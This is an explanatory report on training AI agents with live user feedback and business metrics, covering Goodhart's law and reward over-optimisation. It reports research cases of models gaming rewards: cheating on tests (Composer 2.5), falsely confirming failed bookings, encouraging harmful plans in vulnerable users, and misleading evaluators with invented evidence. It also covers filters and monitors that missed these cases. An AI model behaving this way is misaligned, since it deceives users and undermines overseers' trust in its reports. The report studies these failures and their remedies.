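For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor used hints similar to those in OpenClaw-RL. During training, if the model calls a tool that isn't available, Cursor inserts a reminder at that point listing the available tools. The reminder makes the wrong tool less likely and a valid one more likely, and the model learns from this change in probabilities for that turn only. The rest of the run still receives its ordinary reward. Cursor also used hints to improve coding style and communication, but it has not published a comparison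 showing how much the hints helped.

Hints require someone to identify the mistake first. That is easy when a tool returns an error, but much harder when the agent misunderstood the request in its second step and wrote correct code for the wrong feature. TRAVERSE showed that models often fail to find the first mistake in a long agent run.

Another approach is to reward each step separately. Wang and colleagues added the judge's average vote on each step to the final result. Accuracy rose from 19% to 25% for agents using tools to solve competition maths problems, and from 31% to 33% for agents operating a computer's graphical interface. These experiments had no users, and the team measured the computer-use result on the same tasks it had trained on. The team also compared several attempts at each task, which a live service usually cannot do.

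Feedback on long runs also arrives late. In March 2026, users usually responded within an hour when Composer suggested an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for several hours, which would make feedback less frequent but clearer, since the user would judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

A five-hour cycle does not suit such tasks well. If a programmer starts a job in the evening and reviews it 15 hours later, Cursor may have released three newer versions by then. The company could wait for the feedback, but then it would update the model less often. If it used only the feedback that arrived in time, it would train mostly on short tasks and quick reactions. The remaining option is to use feedback on older versions and correct for the difference between the versions.

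### What it costs to reuse old data

The standard correction gives each old action an *importance weight*:

w = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

If the new version is twice as likely as the old one to take an action, each example of that action from the old version counts twice. The resulting estimate is right on average, provided the old version sometimes took each action that the new one might take, but the weighting makes it much noisier.

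For example, version 12 of the shop's agent asks for a photo of the damaged goods in 1% of conversations, and version 13 does so in 50%. In 10,000 old conversations, the agent asked for a photo about 100 times, and each of those conversations now has a weight of 50. Half of the estimate therefore depends on 100 conversations, so a few unusual customers can distort it. Dividing the number of old conversations by the average of w² gives a rough estimate of how many new conversations would be equally informative. Here the average is about 25, so the 10,000 old conversations are only about as informative as 400 new ones.

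Long runs are worse because the weights of all the steps multiply. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at every step. The old version chose each action half the time, and the new one chooses them 55% and 45% of the time. The average of w² is then 1.01 for one step and 1.01 to the power of *T* for a run of *T* steps.

| Steps in each run | Average of w² | What 100,000 old runs are worth |
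|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | About 99,000 new runs |
| 100 | 2.7 | About 37,000 |
| 500 | 145 | About 690 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | About 5 |

A change that hardly matters for Tab can therefore make old data almost useless for an agent that works for hours. Developers usually weight each token separately instead of multiplying the weights over the whole run. This keeps the weights from exploding, but it ignores how earlier choices changed the situations the agent later faced, so the estimate is no longer correct on average.

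Most methods also limit, or *clip*, the weights. OpenClaw-RL uses limits of 0.8 and 1.28. Once an action's weight passes the limit in the direction that training favours, that action stops affecting the update. Clipping prevents a few actions from dominating the update, but the model also learns less from the actions whose weights have changed most.

Cursor mainly tries to keep its data fresh. During Composer 2's simulated training, it sent new weights to the servers even in the middle of a run, so a more recent version of the model produced the later steps. It also switched to the plain log(π / π₀) to estimate the KL penalty, because a popular formula is precise when the two models are similar but becomes extremely noisy as they diverge.

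Some stale data can still be worthwhile. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provided servers for Composer 2's training, told Sequoia Capital that waiting for every simulated session to finish before each update would leave about half of the computing capacity idle. Dzhulgakov estimated that using slightly old data might lower the quality of the updates by a few percent, which the extra training more than makes up for. Those sessions lasted minutes, so the loss would probably be larger for live tasks whose feedback arrives the next day.

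### Live feedback in later systems

Other companies, such as Keeta and Intercom, also train on live results, but less directly or in larger batches. RLinf said in October 2025 that it was preparing to test its own training loop in a real business.

After Cursor described Composer's live training, SpaceX bought the company for $60 billion, according to Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. The editor has been called Grok Build since November 30, 2026, as Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*, from August, describes reinforcement learning on programming and office tasks, and SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a longer training run with more tasks that take many hours. Neither announcement mentions training on live users, so it is unclear whether these models are trained in a cycle like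 Composer's.

Cursor also uses live feedback to decide what to train on. In *Recursive Model Improvement*, Robinson (2026) explains that the company sorts users' ratings and comments by the weakness they reveal, and runs A/B tests to see which version people prefer. Engineers then turn these findings into new tests and harder training tasks. In one kind of task, the agent must rebuild a deleted feature and earns its reward when all the program's tests pass. An agent can still cheat on such tests, as Composer 2.5 did, but it can't raise its reward by pleasing or avoiding the user.

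## Why a proxy stops tracking its target

Training can make a metric a worse guide to quality, because it changes the behaviour that made the metric reliable. At Meta, heart reactions correlated with higher retention, but training on them made the model say goodbye early. Composer's reward worked for ordinary edits, but the model also learned from it to avoid risky ones. A small calculation shows how this can happen.

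### Proxy, target and over-optimisation

A *proxy* scores every possible behaviour, and the company uses the scores to choose between behaviours. The *target* is the real value of those behaviours to the company or the user, which nobody can observe for every reply. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once people try to use it to control something. This became *Goodhart's law*, usually shortened to the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between proxy and goal because of optimisation.

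*Over-optimisation* is easier to test for. Let Ĵ be the agent's average score on the proxy and J its average on the target. Training has gone too far when an update moves them in opposite directions:

Ĵ(new) > Ĵ(old), but J(new) < J(old)

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this test but warns that it misses some reward hacking. The agent may have used the trick before training began, or the proxy may rise while the target stays the same.

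### One refund request under increasing pressure

Suppose the shop rewards its agent when a customer does not write again within a day. A customer makes a valid refund request, and the agent can issue the refund, brush the customer off by promising that a colleague will be in touch, or wrongly refuse. The numbers in this example are invented, and value is on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Reply | Share before training | Metric (chance that the customer stays quiet) | Value |
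|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 0.70 | 0.8 |
| Brush-off | 5% | 0.85 | −0.3 |
| Wrong | 35% | 0.20 | −0.5 |

Before training, the correlation between metric and value is 0.87, so the shop has good reason to trust the metric. Brush-offs score highest, but they are too rare to affect the correlation much.

Training then multiplies each reply's share by exp(b × metric) and rescales the shares to add up to 100%. A larger b means stronger training.

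| b | Correct | Brush-off | Wrong | Mean metric | Mean value | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 5% | 35% | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 8% | 16% | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 82% | 14% | 4% | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 37% | 63% | 0% | 0.79 | 0.11 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 3% | 97% | 0% | 0.85 | −0.27 | 2.8 |

At first, training mainly removes wrong replies, so the metric and the value rise together. By b = 5 few wrong replies remain, and the metric can rise much further only if brush-offs replace correct replies. The value peaks there at about 0.59 and drops below its starting level at about b = 16, while the metric keeps rising. At b = 20 the correlation between the metric and the value is close to −1.

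The same formula describes training with a KL penalty. If β is the strength of the penalty, the policy that maximises the penalised reward is exactly this reweighting with b = 1/β. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this result in its experiments. A penalty of β = 0.2 gives the row for b = 5, and a weaker penalty of β = 0.05 gives the row for b = 20. The shop can't tell from the metric column which of the two is better.

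### Four ways a proxy can be wrong

The refund metric is biased, because it consistently overrates one kind of reply. Other proxies fail differently, and stronger training affects them differently.

| Proxy | Example | Effect of stronger training |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Some customers press the wrong thumb | The target usually rises, but by less than the metric |
| Biased | Customers stay quiet after a brush-off | The target can fall |
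| Valid only for past behaviour | Longer explanations pleased customers when none exceeded 150 words | The gain stops or reverses once replies become much longer |
| Alterable by the agent | The metric counts closed tickets, and the agent can close them | The metric rises whatever happens to the target |

Manheim and Garrabrant call the effect of noise *regressional*. If quality and noise both follow a normal distribution, only part of a high score reflects quality:

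expected quality above average = (score above average) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, a reply that scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better. The shop gains less than the scores suggest, but choosing higher-scoring replies still helps. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. For example, if a logging bug sometimes records one thumbs-up as a thousand, the highest-scoring replies will be those that triggered the bug.

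Bias in the scores matters only when it differs between kinds of reply, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

A proxy that tracks its target only for past behaviour leads to what Manheim and Garrabrant call an *extremal* effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that this effect is harder to anticipate than noise, because the relationship between proxy and target can change sharply outside the observed range.

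In their remaining two variants, somebody acts on the system. In the *causal* one, the person using the metric breaks its link with the goal, like a teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them more. In the *adversarial* one, another party with different goals breaks the link. An agent can learn to close unsolved tickets without any hostile intent if training reinforces closing them.

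### How far a reward model can be pushed

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality rises and falls under this kind of pressure. Because human judgements were too expensive, a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. This "gold" model compared pairs of replies, and the team trained smaller proxy models on up to 90,000 of its comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. With reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

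R = d · (α − γ · log d), where d = √KL

KL is the divergence from the starting model, and α and γ (β in the paper) are constants fitted to the data. A larger γ means the proxy's errors start lowering the gold score sooner. According to this formula, the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/γ − 1), and the whole gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. When the model instead wrote n replies and the proxy picked the best, the curve was R = d · (α − γ · d), and the whole gain disappears at twice the peak distance.

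Proxies tracked the gold score better when they were larger or trained on more data. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Using a language model with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion barely changed the distance at which the gold score peaked. Training directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, doesn't help either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits those methods.

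Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They also proved a limit on the gain under a simplified model of replies:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread in the replies' true quality, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a reply is relevant to a request. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit, and the proxy's errors may lower the actual gain. More data helps only slowly. If the gain were proportional to √log M, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, would raise it by only about 40%. This growth rate fits the experimental results well, although a plain logarithm fits almost as well for the smallest proxy.

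In both studies, the gold model supplied the labels and defined quality, so the labels were unbiased. The shop's labels are biased because customers who are brushed off stay quiet. Recording a million more of these customers would only make a reward model better at predicting their silence.

### A formal definition of reward hacking

An agent can pass its peak and still be better than before training. At b = 10, the refund agent's value has dropped from 0.59 to 0.50, well above the original 0.29. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, draw the line at the starting policy. Their definition has two parts:

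1. A proxy counts as reasonable if its correlation with the true reward, r, is above zero across the situations and actions that the starting policy produces.
2. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy.

The refund agent meets this definition when b is above about 16. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, the true reward is a short total commute and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate when people drive normally. Self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the slip roads, which kept motorway traffic flowing freely but stopped the cars behind them from ever joining it.

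Under an earlier definition by Skalse and colleagues, a proxy is hackable if it scores the worse of two policies higher for at least one pair. This is true of almost every practical proxy, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that the definition doesn't show whether training on the proxy turns out well or badly. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is more informative but excludes tricks that cancel only part of an improvement. Under their definition, Meta's farewells would count as hacking only if the chatbot had become worse overall than the version without the heart reward.

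The definition also leads to a guarantee:

true gain / σ ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain / σ̂ − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

σ and σ̂ are the standard deviations of the true reward and the proxy before training. χ² is a measure of how far the policy has moved, and it grows quickly when rare behaviour becomes common. For the refund agent, the formula guarantees a gain in value of at least 0.15 at b = 2 and 0.24 at b = 5, and the actual gains are 0.21 and 0.30. At b = 20 it guarantees nothing. A shop could estimate r and σ by having people grade a random sample of old replies, then calculate a safe distance before it trains. But the guarantee does not apply if the new agent does anything that the old one never did.

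### The argument against training on business metrics

The argument has three premises:

1. The metric omits something that matters.
2. The agent can reach behaviour in which the omission counts.
3. Training is strong enough to find that behaviour.

If all three are true, training will eventually trade away what the metric omits. The harm depends on what was omitted and how far training goes.

Business metrics omit things. Containment, for example, is the same whether a customer's problem was solved or the customer gave up. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a reward as a compression of many qualities into one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may score the same. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) prove that an agent with limited effort will put too little into qualities that nobody measures. They expect the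 problem to grow as agents get more tools, because tools also have to work together. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so a company that adds one test per tool leaves more and more pairs untested.

Omitting a quality from a business metric may be harmless. Wang and Huang assume that each quality takes separate effort, but looking up the right order makes a refund reply both more accurate and less likely to bring the customer back. They also compare the agent with the best possible one, so their proof can hold even if training improves every quality. To show that the omission does harm, someone has to grade the omitted quality directly and find that it falls as the metric rises. Checking the metric before training is not enough, because the refund metric would pass.

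The premise about reachable behaviour is less likely to hold for an agent with few tools and strict permissions. If the refund agent never gave brush-offs, multiplying their share by any number would still give zero. If it gave them only rarely, they would still overtake correct replies, but at a higher b: about 89 if they start at one in a million, compared with about 17 if they start at 5%.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether a model can find such behaviour without being told to look for it. They simulated 32 real sets of rules as they stood before regulators or companies closed known loopholes, then trained a model to get a high score under each. The model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes. In an airline simulation that rewarded cheap travel, it proposed buying a ticket with a connection at the real destination and skipping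 the last flight. Another model simulated the outcomes, so the experiment shows that training can find such plans but not that an agent could carry them out. The best way to find out whether the shop's agent could do so would be to search deliberately for exploits using its actual tools and permissions.

The most disputable premise for current products is that training is strong enough. Companies often train cautiously, as Meta did when it chose an earlier version of its ad-writing model. But *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had gone through reinforcement learning, hacked far more than the closely related DeepSeek-V3 on the same tasks. Liu, Mou and colleagues found that repeated prompting, with the same number of attempts but no changes to the weights, uncovered only 43% of the loopholes. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*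 (2026) reports misaligned behaviour in models rewarded only for being persuasive.

These results show that training can be strong enough, but not that a particular product has reached that point. The company can check by grading samples from several stages of training. If the target is still rising at the last stage, training has not reached that point, though it may later.

Even if all three premises hold, the argument supports limiting optimisation more than banning it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, imperfect goal will cause a catastrophe. It also proves that weaker optimisation of an imperfect goal can leave people better off than no optimisation at all. The catastrophe result assumes an agent that optimises perfectly, in a world where the value of one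 outcome reveals little about the value of others. A refund agent operates under very different conditions, but it too does best with a moderate level of optimisation.

### Remedies and the premises they attack

| Remedy | Premise it attacks | Result for the refund agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several metrics | The metric omits something | Correct replies win at any b if one metric checks the payment | The metrics may share a blind spot |
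| Constraints | The agent can reach the bad behaviour | Value of about 0.75 if brush-offs stay at 5% | Somebody has to define and detect a brush-off |
| Early stopping | Training is strong enough | Value of at most 0.59 | The metric does not show when to stop |
| Repairs after each hack | The metric omits something | A penalty above 0.15 makes brush-offs lose | The next hack is still unknown |

Adding metrics helps only if they measure something the existing ones miss. YouTube's engineers have about 100 signals and combinations to consider when approximating viewers' long-term satisfaction, according to *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026). For the shop, counting closed tickets would add little to counting quiet customers, because brush-offs score well on both. Checking whether the money arrived would help far more. If that check scores 1 or 0 and the shop averages it with the old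 metric, correct replies score 0.85 and brush-offs 0.43.

A company that cannot name the missing quality can train against many possible proxies at once. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) does this with every proxy that correlates well enough with the true reward. This is more cautious than trusting one metric, but the company still has to judge how strong the correlation is.

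A constraint sets a limit that holds however much other measures improve. With a weighted sum, the shop has to guess how large the penalty should be. If it subtracts 0.10 for each brush-off, brush-offs still score 0.75 against 0.70 for correct replies, so training eventually favors brush-offs. When Liu, Mou and colleagues multiplied the penalties in their simulations by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loopholes but still found most of them.

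Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints move the difficulty from writing a reward to writing the constraints. This is true of vague requirements such as "be helpful", but a constraint is the better choice when software can enforce it, because the shop can block any refund promise that has no matching payment without deciding how many quiet customers would offset a false promise.

Early stopping works whatever the flaw in the metric, provided the agent improves before it gets worse. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping sooner and gave no better gold score at a given distance, though they suspect this depends on the training settings. The shop needs some direct measure of value to decide when to stop. By grading 200 replies, it could estimate the refund agent's mean value to within about 0.07, which is easily enough to distinguish b = 5 from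 b = 20.

Agents that take many steps need a different kind of limit. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy to give insulin to simulated patients, using a proxy reward that put too much weight on saving money. Penalising doses that differed from the starting policy's produced no improvement, because small changes in dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising unusual glucose levels as well as unusual doses closed about 86% of the gap between the starting policy and one trained on the true reward. The team used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength for this result, but a company would have to choose one without it.

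Repairing the reward is the most common response, and Cursor did it for both of Composer's tricks. It works well when it removes the cause. Liu, Mou and colleagues added a new rule after each loophole their model found, and in five simulations they continued for 100 rounds. The model kept finding loopholes throughout, and later ones often used the same mechanism while complying with the new wording. A shop that bans the phrase "a colleague will be in touch" can likewise expect its agent to make the same promise in other words. A rule that a colleague must actually receive the ticket is harder to get around.

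Developers can also look for hacks before training. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a separate agent searched the coding environments for exploits and found many that the developers had not seen. The developers repaired the environments and repeated the search until it found none. This protects customers better than waiting for complaints, but it misses any exploit the searching agent cannot find. It also requires an environment that developers can repair, such as a test program, and they cannot stop real customers from going quiet after a brush-off.

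*Countdown-Code* (2026) compared several fixes in a small test environment. Penalizing each detected hack let the true reward recover and keep improving during training. Removing examples of hacking from the earlier training data kept hacking close to zero throughout. All the fixes needed some access to the true reward or to labels showing which runs involved hacking. A shop can get such labels for refunds from its payment database, but it has no comparable record of whether a customer received good advice.

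## Models that influence their raters, and users who steer the model

*Feedback gaming* is reward hacking that works by influencing or deceiving the person who gives the feedback. For example, a refund agent can persuade a customer to give it a good rating, but persuasion doesn't change whether the payment database records a refund. If the payment fails, the agent can still earn a thumbs-up in three ways.

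| What the agent does | Example | Effect on the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Pleases the customer | It praises the customer's patience | Feels better, but still has no refund |
| Deceives the customer | It writes that the money is on its way | Believes this until the money fails to arrive |
| Changes what the customer wants | It suggests that repairing the headphones would be more satisfying | Stops asking for the refund |

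*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses "feedback gaming" for exploiting flaws in the feedback users already give, and keeps the older term "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in a person's values. Pleasing a customer is part of good service, but it becomes feedback gaming when training makes the agent more charming instead of more useful. A deceived customer will probably complain eventually, but one who no longer wants the refund has no reason to, so the shop may never find out.

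Rewarding engagement can also encourage behaviour that users dislike. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) studies manipulative replies to users who try to leave a conversation. It suggests that anger may briefly keep people there because they stay to complain or correct the chatbot.

### What the agent knows about its rater

A paid annotator usually rates conversations they took no part in, so the model has no information about them and can raise its reward only with tricks that work on most annotators. A customer who rates their own conversation has told the agent what they want and often how they feel, and the model can use this to influence their rating. Williams and colleagues point out that the same is true of annotators who chat with the model themselves.

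In an invented example, some users ask a chatbot whether to go through with a bad idea, and 2% of them like to hear encouragement. Users rate the replies from 1 to 10.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Rating from the 2% | Rating from the others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always advises caution | 4 | 7 | 6.94 |
| Always encourages | 9 | 3 | 3.12 |
| Encourages only the 2% | 9 | 7 | 7.04 |

A chatbot that cannot tell the two groups apart gets the best ratings by always advising caution. If it can tell them apart, the 2% rate it 5 points higher, but this raises its average rating by only 0.1, so a company that watches the average would hardly notice.

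The chatbot doesn't have to be certain about a user. If *q* is the chance that the user belongs to the 2%, encouragement earns more when

9q + 3(1 − q) > 4q + 7(1 − q)

which is true for any *q* above 4/9, or about 44%.

### The booking agent that hides an error

Williams and colleagues tested whether training would find such strategies in four simulated settings.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
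|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user is tempted by, for example, gambling or violence | To encourage the user |
| Booking | The booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see | To hide the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

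A language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the team sampled 160 conversations of each type and labelled the highest-rated sixteenth thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. They trained the agent on these labelled conversations with KTO, which doesn't need pairs of replies. The updated agent then produced the conversations for the next round.

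Training only on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations helps a rare trick spread. Suppose an agent lies in 3 of 160 conversations, and those 3 are among the 10 top-rated conversations used as positive examples. Lying then appears in 30% of the examples the agent learns to imitate, up from about 2% of all its conversations.

The agent was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained for safety. At first it behaved acceptably except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

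In one booking conversation, a user wants three tickets to *Hamilton* for their parents' anniversary. The agent asks for the details and calls the booking tool, which reports a database error. An honest agent would mention the error, but the simulated users tended to rate that badly. During training, the agent learned three ways to avoid the bad rating. It claimed that the booking had succeeded, questioned whether the user should go at all (in one case because of the weather in New York), or kept asking for details as if nothing had happened. Composer avoided a penalty in much the same way by asking unnecessary clarifying questions.

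The false confirmation deceives the user, and the remark about the weather is an attempt to change what the user wants. Both work because the user gives the rating before learning that there are no tickets.

### Learning whom to mislead

In these experiments, every simulated user gave feedback that the agent could exploit. That is plausible for bookings, because users can't see the tool's error, but not for therapy, where many people would value honest advice. So the team repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of vulnerable and other users. The agent received a short description of each user, and the descriptions of vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

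Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the agent learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving other users appropriate advice. It treated the vulnerable users about as badly as it did when they made up a much larger share of users.

In further tests, the researchers removed the hints about gullibility. In one version, the only difference was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The agent learned to exploit the vulnerable users faster than before, perhaps because describing users as gullible had made it more careful. In another version, both groups sent identical opening messages, so the agent had to learn about the user during the conversation. It behaved harmfully with 75% of the vulnerable users and 20% of the others.

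In these later tests, half the users were vulnerable, which makes a vague cue much more useful. In the invented example, encouragement is worthwhile at a 50% share even without a cue, because 50% is above the 44% threshold. At a 2% share, a cue has to be about 39 times as common among vulnerable users as among others to make encouragement worthwhile. The 2% experiment gave the agent a very clear cue, so it does not show that an agent could pick out such a small group from vague hints.

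### Why safety data and filtering did little

The team first tried to prevent the harm by adding examples of safe behaviour from public datasets to every round of training. This helped little, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several instructions, including one based on a written set of principles and one that graded harm from 1 to 5, and also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the agent from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the agent then steered more users away from booking. GPT-4o-mini had been too lenient, even though its instructions explained that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding an error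 was deceptive.

Filtering failed for a different reason in the therapy setting, where the judge recognised most harmful conversations. A blog post also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* explains that the agent still learned from the conversations that passed. Among these, slightly more encouraging replies got better ratings, and the agent extrapolated to extreme encouragement, until the judge was rejecting close to 100% of its conversations. Removing every harmful example is therefore not enough if the ratings of the remaining examples still favour replies that are closer to harmful ones.

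A judge that recognises harmful replies is more useful when it blocks them before users see them. For bookings, software can compare each confirmation with the booking system, which would expose false confirmations. To detect the steering, the company could measure the share of people who ask for a booking and leave without one, and compare it with the share under the previous version.

Standard tests did not reliably reveal the harmful behaviour either. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, and the harmful agents often scored about the same as the original model. The agent trained with 2% vulnerable users showed no difference from the original. Adding safety data improved the therapy agent's scores without removing its harmful behaviour, so a company that relied on these tests could have wrongly concluded that the data had fixed the agent.

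General tests lack the cues that trigger the behaviour. A better test would give the agent the same request with and without a description of a vulnerable user, and compare the replies. Somebody would still have to guess the right cue, and few people would think to test a favourite colour.

Reading the agent's reasoning is also an unreliable check. When the team asked the therapy agent to reason privately before replying, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, the prompt said thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, and the agent reasoned that the doctors were wrong. A monitor that looked only for stated intent to manipulate would miss most of these cases.

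### How much simulated users can show

Williams and colleagues designed these settings to be exploitable. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting, users who took the harmful action had a good experience and rated the chatbot more highly afterwards. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic. They wanted to find out whether manipulation can emerge, and their results cannot be used to estimate how often it happens in real products.

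Simulated users may also react differently from people. The team replies that only a small minority of real users need to give exploitable feedback, and that the number of examples matters more than their share. A large service could easily supply enough examples. If it has a million relevant conversations a day, 2% of them involve vulnerable users and 1% of those users leave a rating, it collects 200 of these ratings daily. But this is enough only if these users reward the same harmful behaviour and share a cue that the agent can learn. Real ratings are also noisier than those of a language model following instructions.

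Real ratings provide some evidence that the incentive exists. Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations that a classifier had flagged as distorting their beliefs. This does not show that a model trained on those ratings would learn to seek out vulnerable people.

A third objection is that the model was small. The team found the same kinds of harm in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, so the effect is not limited to Llama. But all of these models are far weaker than today's leading ones, which might be better at resisting such training or at exploiting users.

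### Retests with more models

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) studied how model size affects the result. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in modified versions of the therapy, advice and politics settings, with half the users vulnerable in each, and measured how much more harmful each model was towards vulnerable users than towards the others.

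| Setting | Correlation between model size and targeted harm |
|---|---|
| Therapy | −0.84 |
| Advice | +0.81 |
| Politics | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer in therapy and more harmful in the other two settings. To find out why, the researchers made the advice setting more like therapy, one step at a time. Telling the model it was a therapist alone removed the link between size and harm. The pattern came close to the therapy result only after they also described the vulnerable users explicitly and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond better to a clear warning that a user is vulnerable, but they are also better at noticing and exploiting a user's wish for approval.

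These correlations come from only 11 models, five of them from the same family. Eshuijs and colleagues also trained their models differently, comparing five replies to the same request, while Williams and colleagues picked the extremes from 160 conversations. A rare harmful reply is less likely to appear among five, so a model's earlier safety training is more likely to protect it. Size alone does not protect a model, since two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as harmful in the therapy setting as the smallest chat models.

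Most of the seven safety benchmarks that the team examined did not predict before training which models were at risk of becoming harmful. A sycophancy benchmark predicted harm in the advice setting, with a correlation of −0.87 between a safe score and later harm, but not in the therapy setting. The models' initial replies were also unreliable predictors, since some models that showed no targeted harm at first later diverged sharply.

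### Competition for customers, voters and readers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained models on simulated market competition instead of ratings. Two versions of a sales pitch, election statement or social media post competed for an audience of 20 simulated people, and the model learned from the winner. The instructions told the models to stay truthful. The table shows the share of messages with each problem before and after training, for the version that also taught the model to predict the audience's comments.

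| Problem | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but El and Zou's headline percentages make some of the changes look larger than they are. Their 14% increase in deceptive marketing means Llama misrepresented about 27 of 1,024 products instead of 23, a difference that could be due to chance. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much clearer. Llama's social media posts became more accurate while winning more readers, so competition does not always make a model's output less accurate.

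In 925 comparisons, human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch 56.2% of the time, so training against a simulated audience can also make a model more persuasive to real people. This result does not show that the false claims persuaded them.

### Tests with people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) give stronger evidence that people reward convincing errors. They trained small models to answer questions about long texts and write programs, using rewards that imitated human judgement. Before and after training, they asked people to decide whether the models' answers were correct. The evaluators had 3 minutes for each question and 10 minutes for each program, earned more for correct decisions and could run the programs.

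Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers after the models were trained, but the models were hardly more accurate. In one version of the question-answering task, evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. In programming, it had learned to write code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try.

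Williams and colleagues cite this study to answer the objection about simulated users. They argue that misleading a stranger should be harder than misleading a user the model knows something about, so real users may be at greater risk. The argument is reasonable for deception, although evaluators with unlimited time would have caught more of the errors. It supports the claim about targeting less well, because the models knew nothing about individual evaluators.

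*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether optimisation can change people's opinions. In three experiments, models including GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 tried to persuade 76,977 adults in the UK. For some models, the team trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change the person's opinion, generated at least 12 candidate replies per turn and sent the highest-scoring one.

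This increased the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 to 9 percentage points, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. Models that their developers had already trained extensively gained only 0.6 points on average. In a follow-up to one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Across the study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

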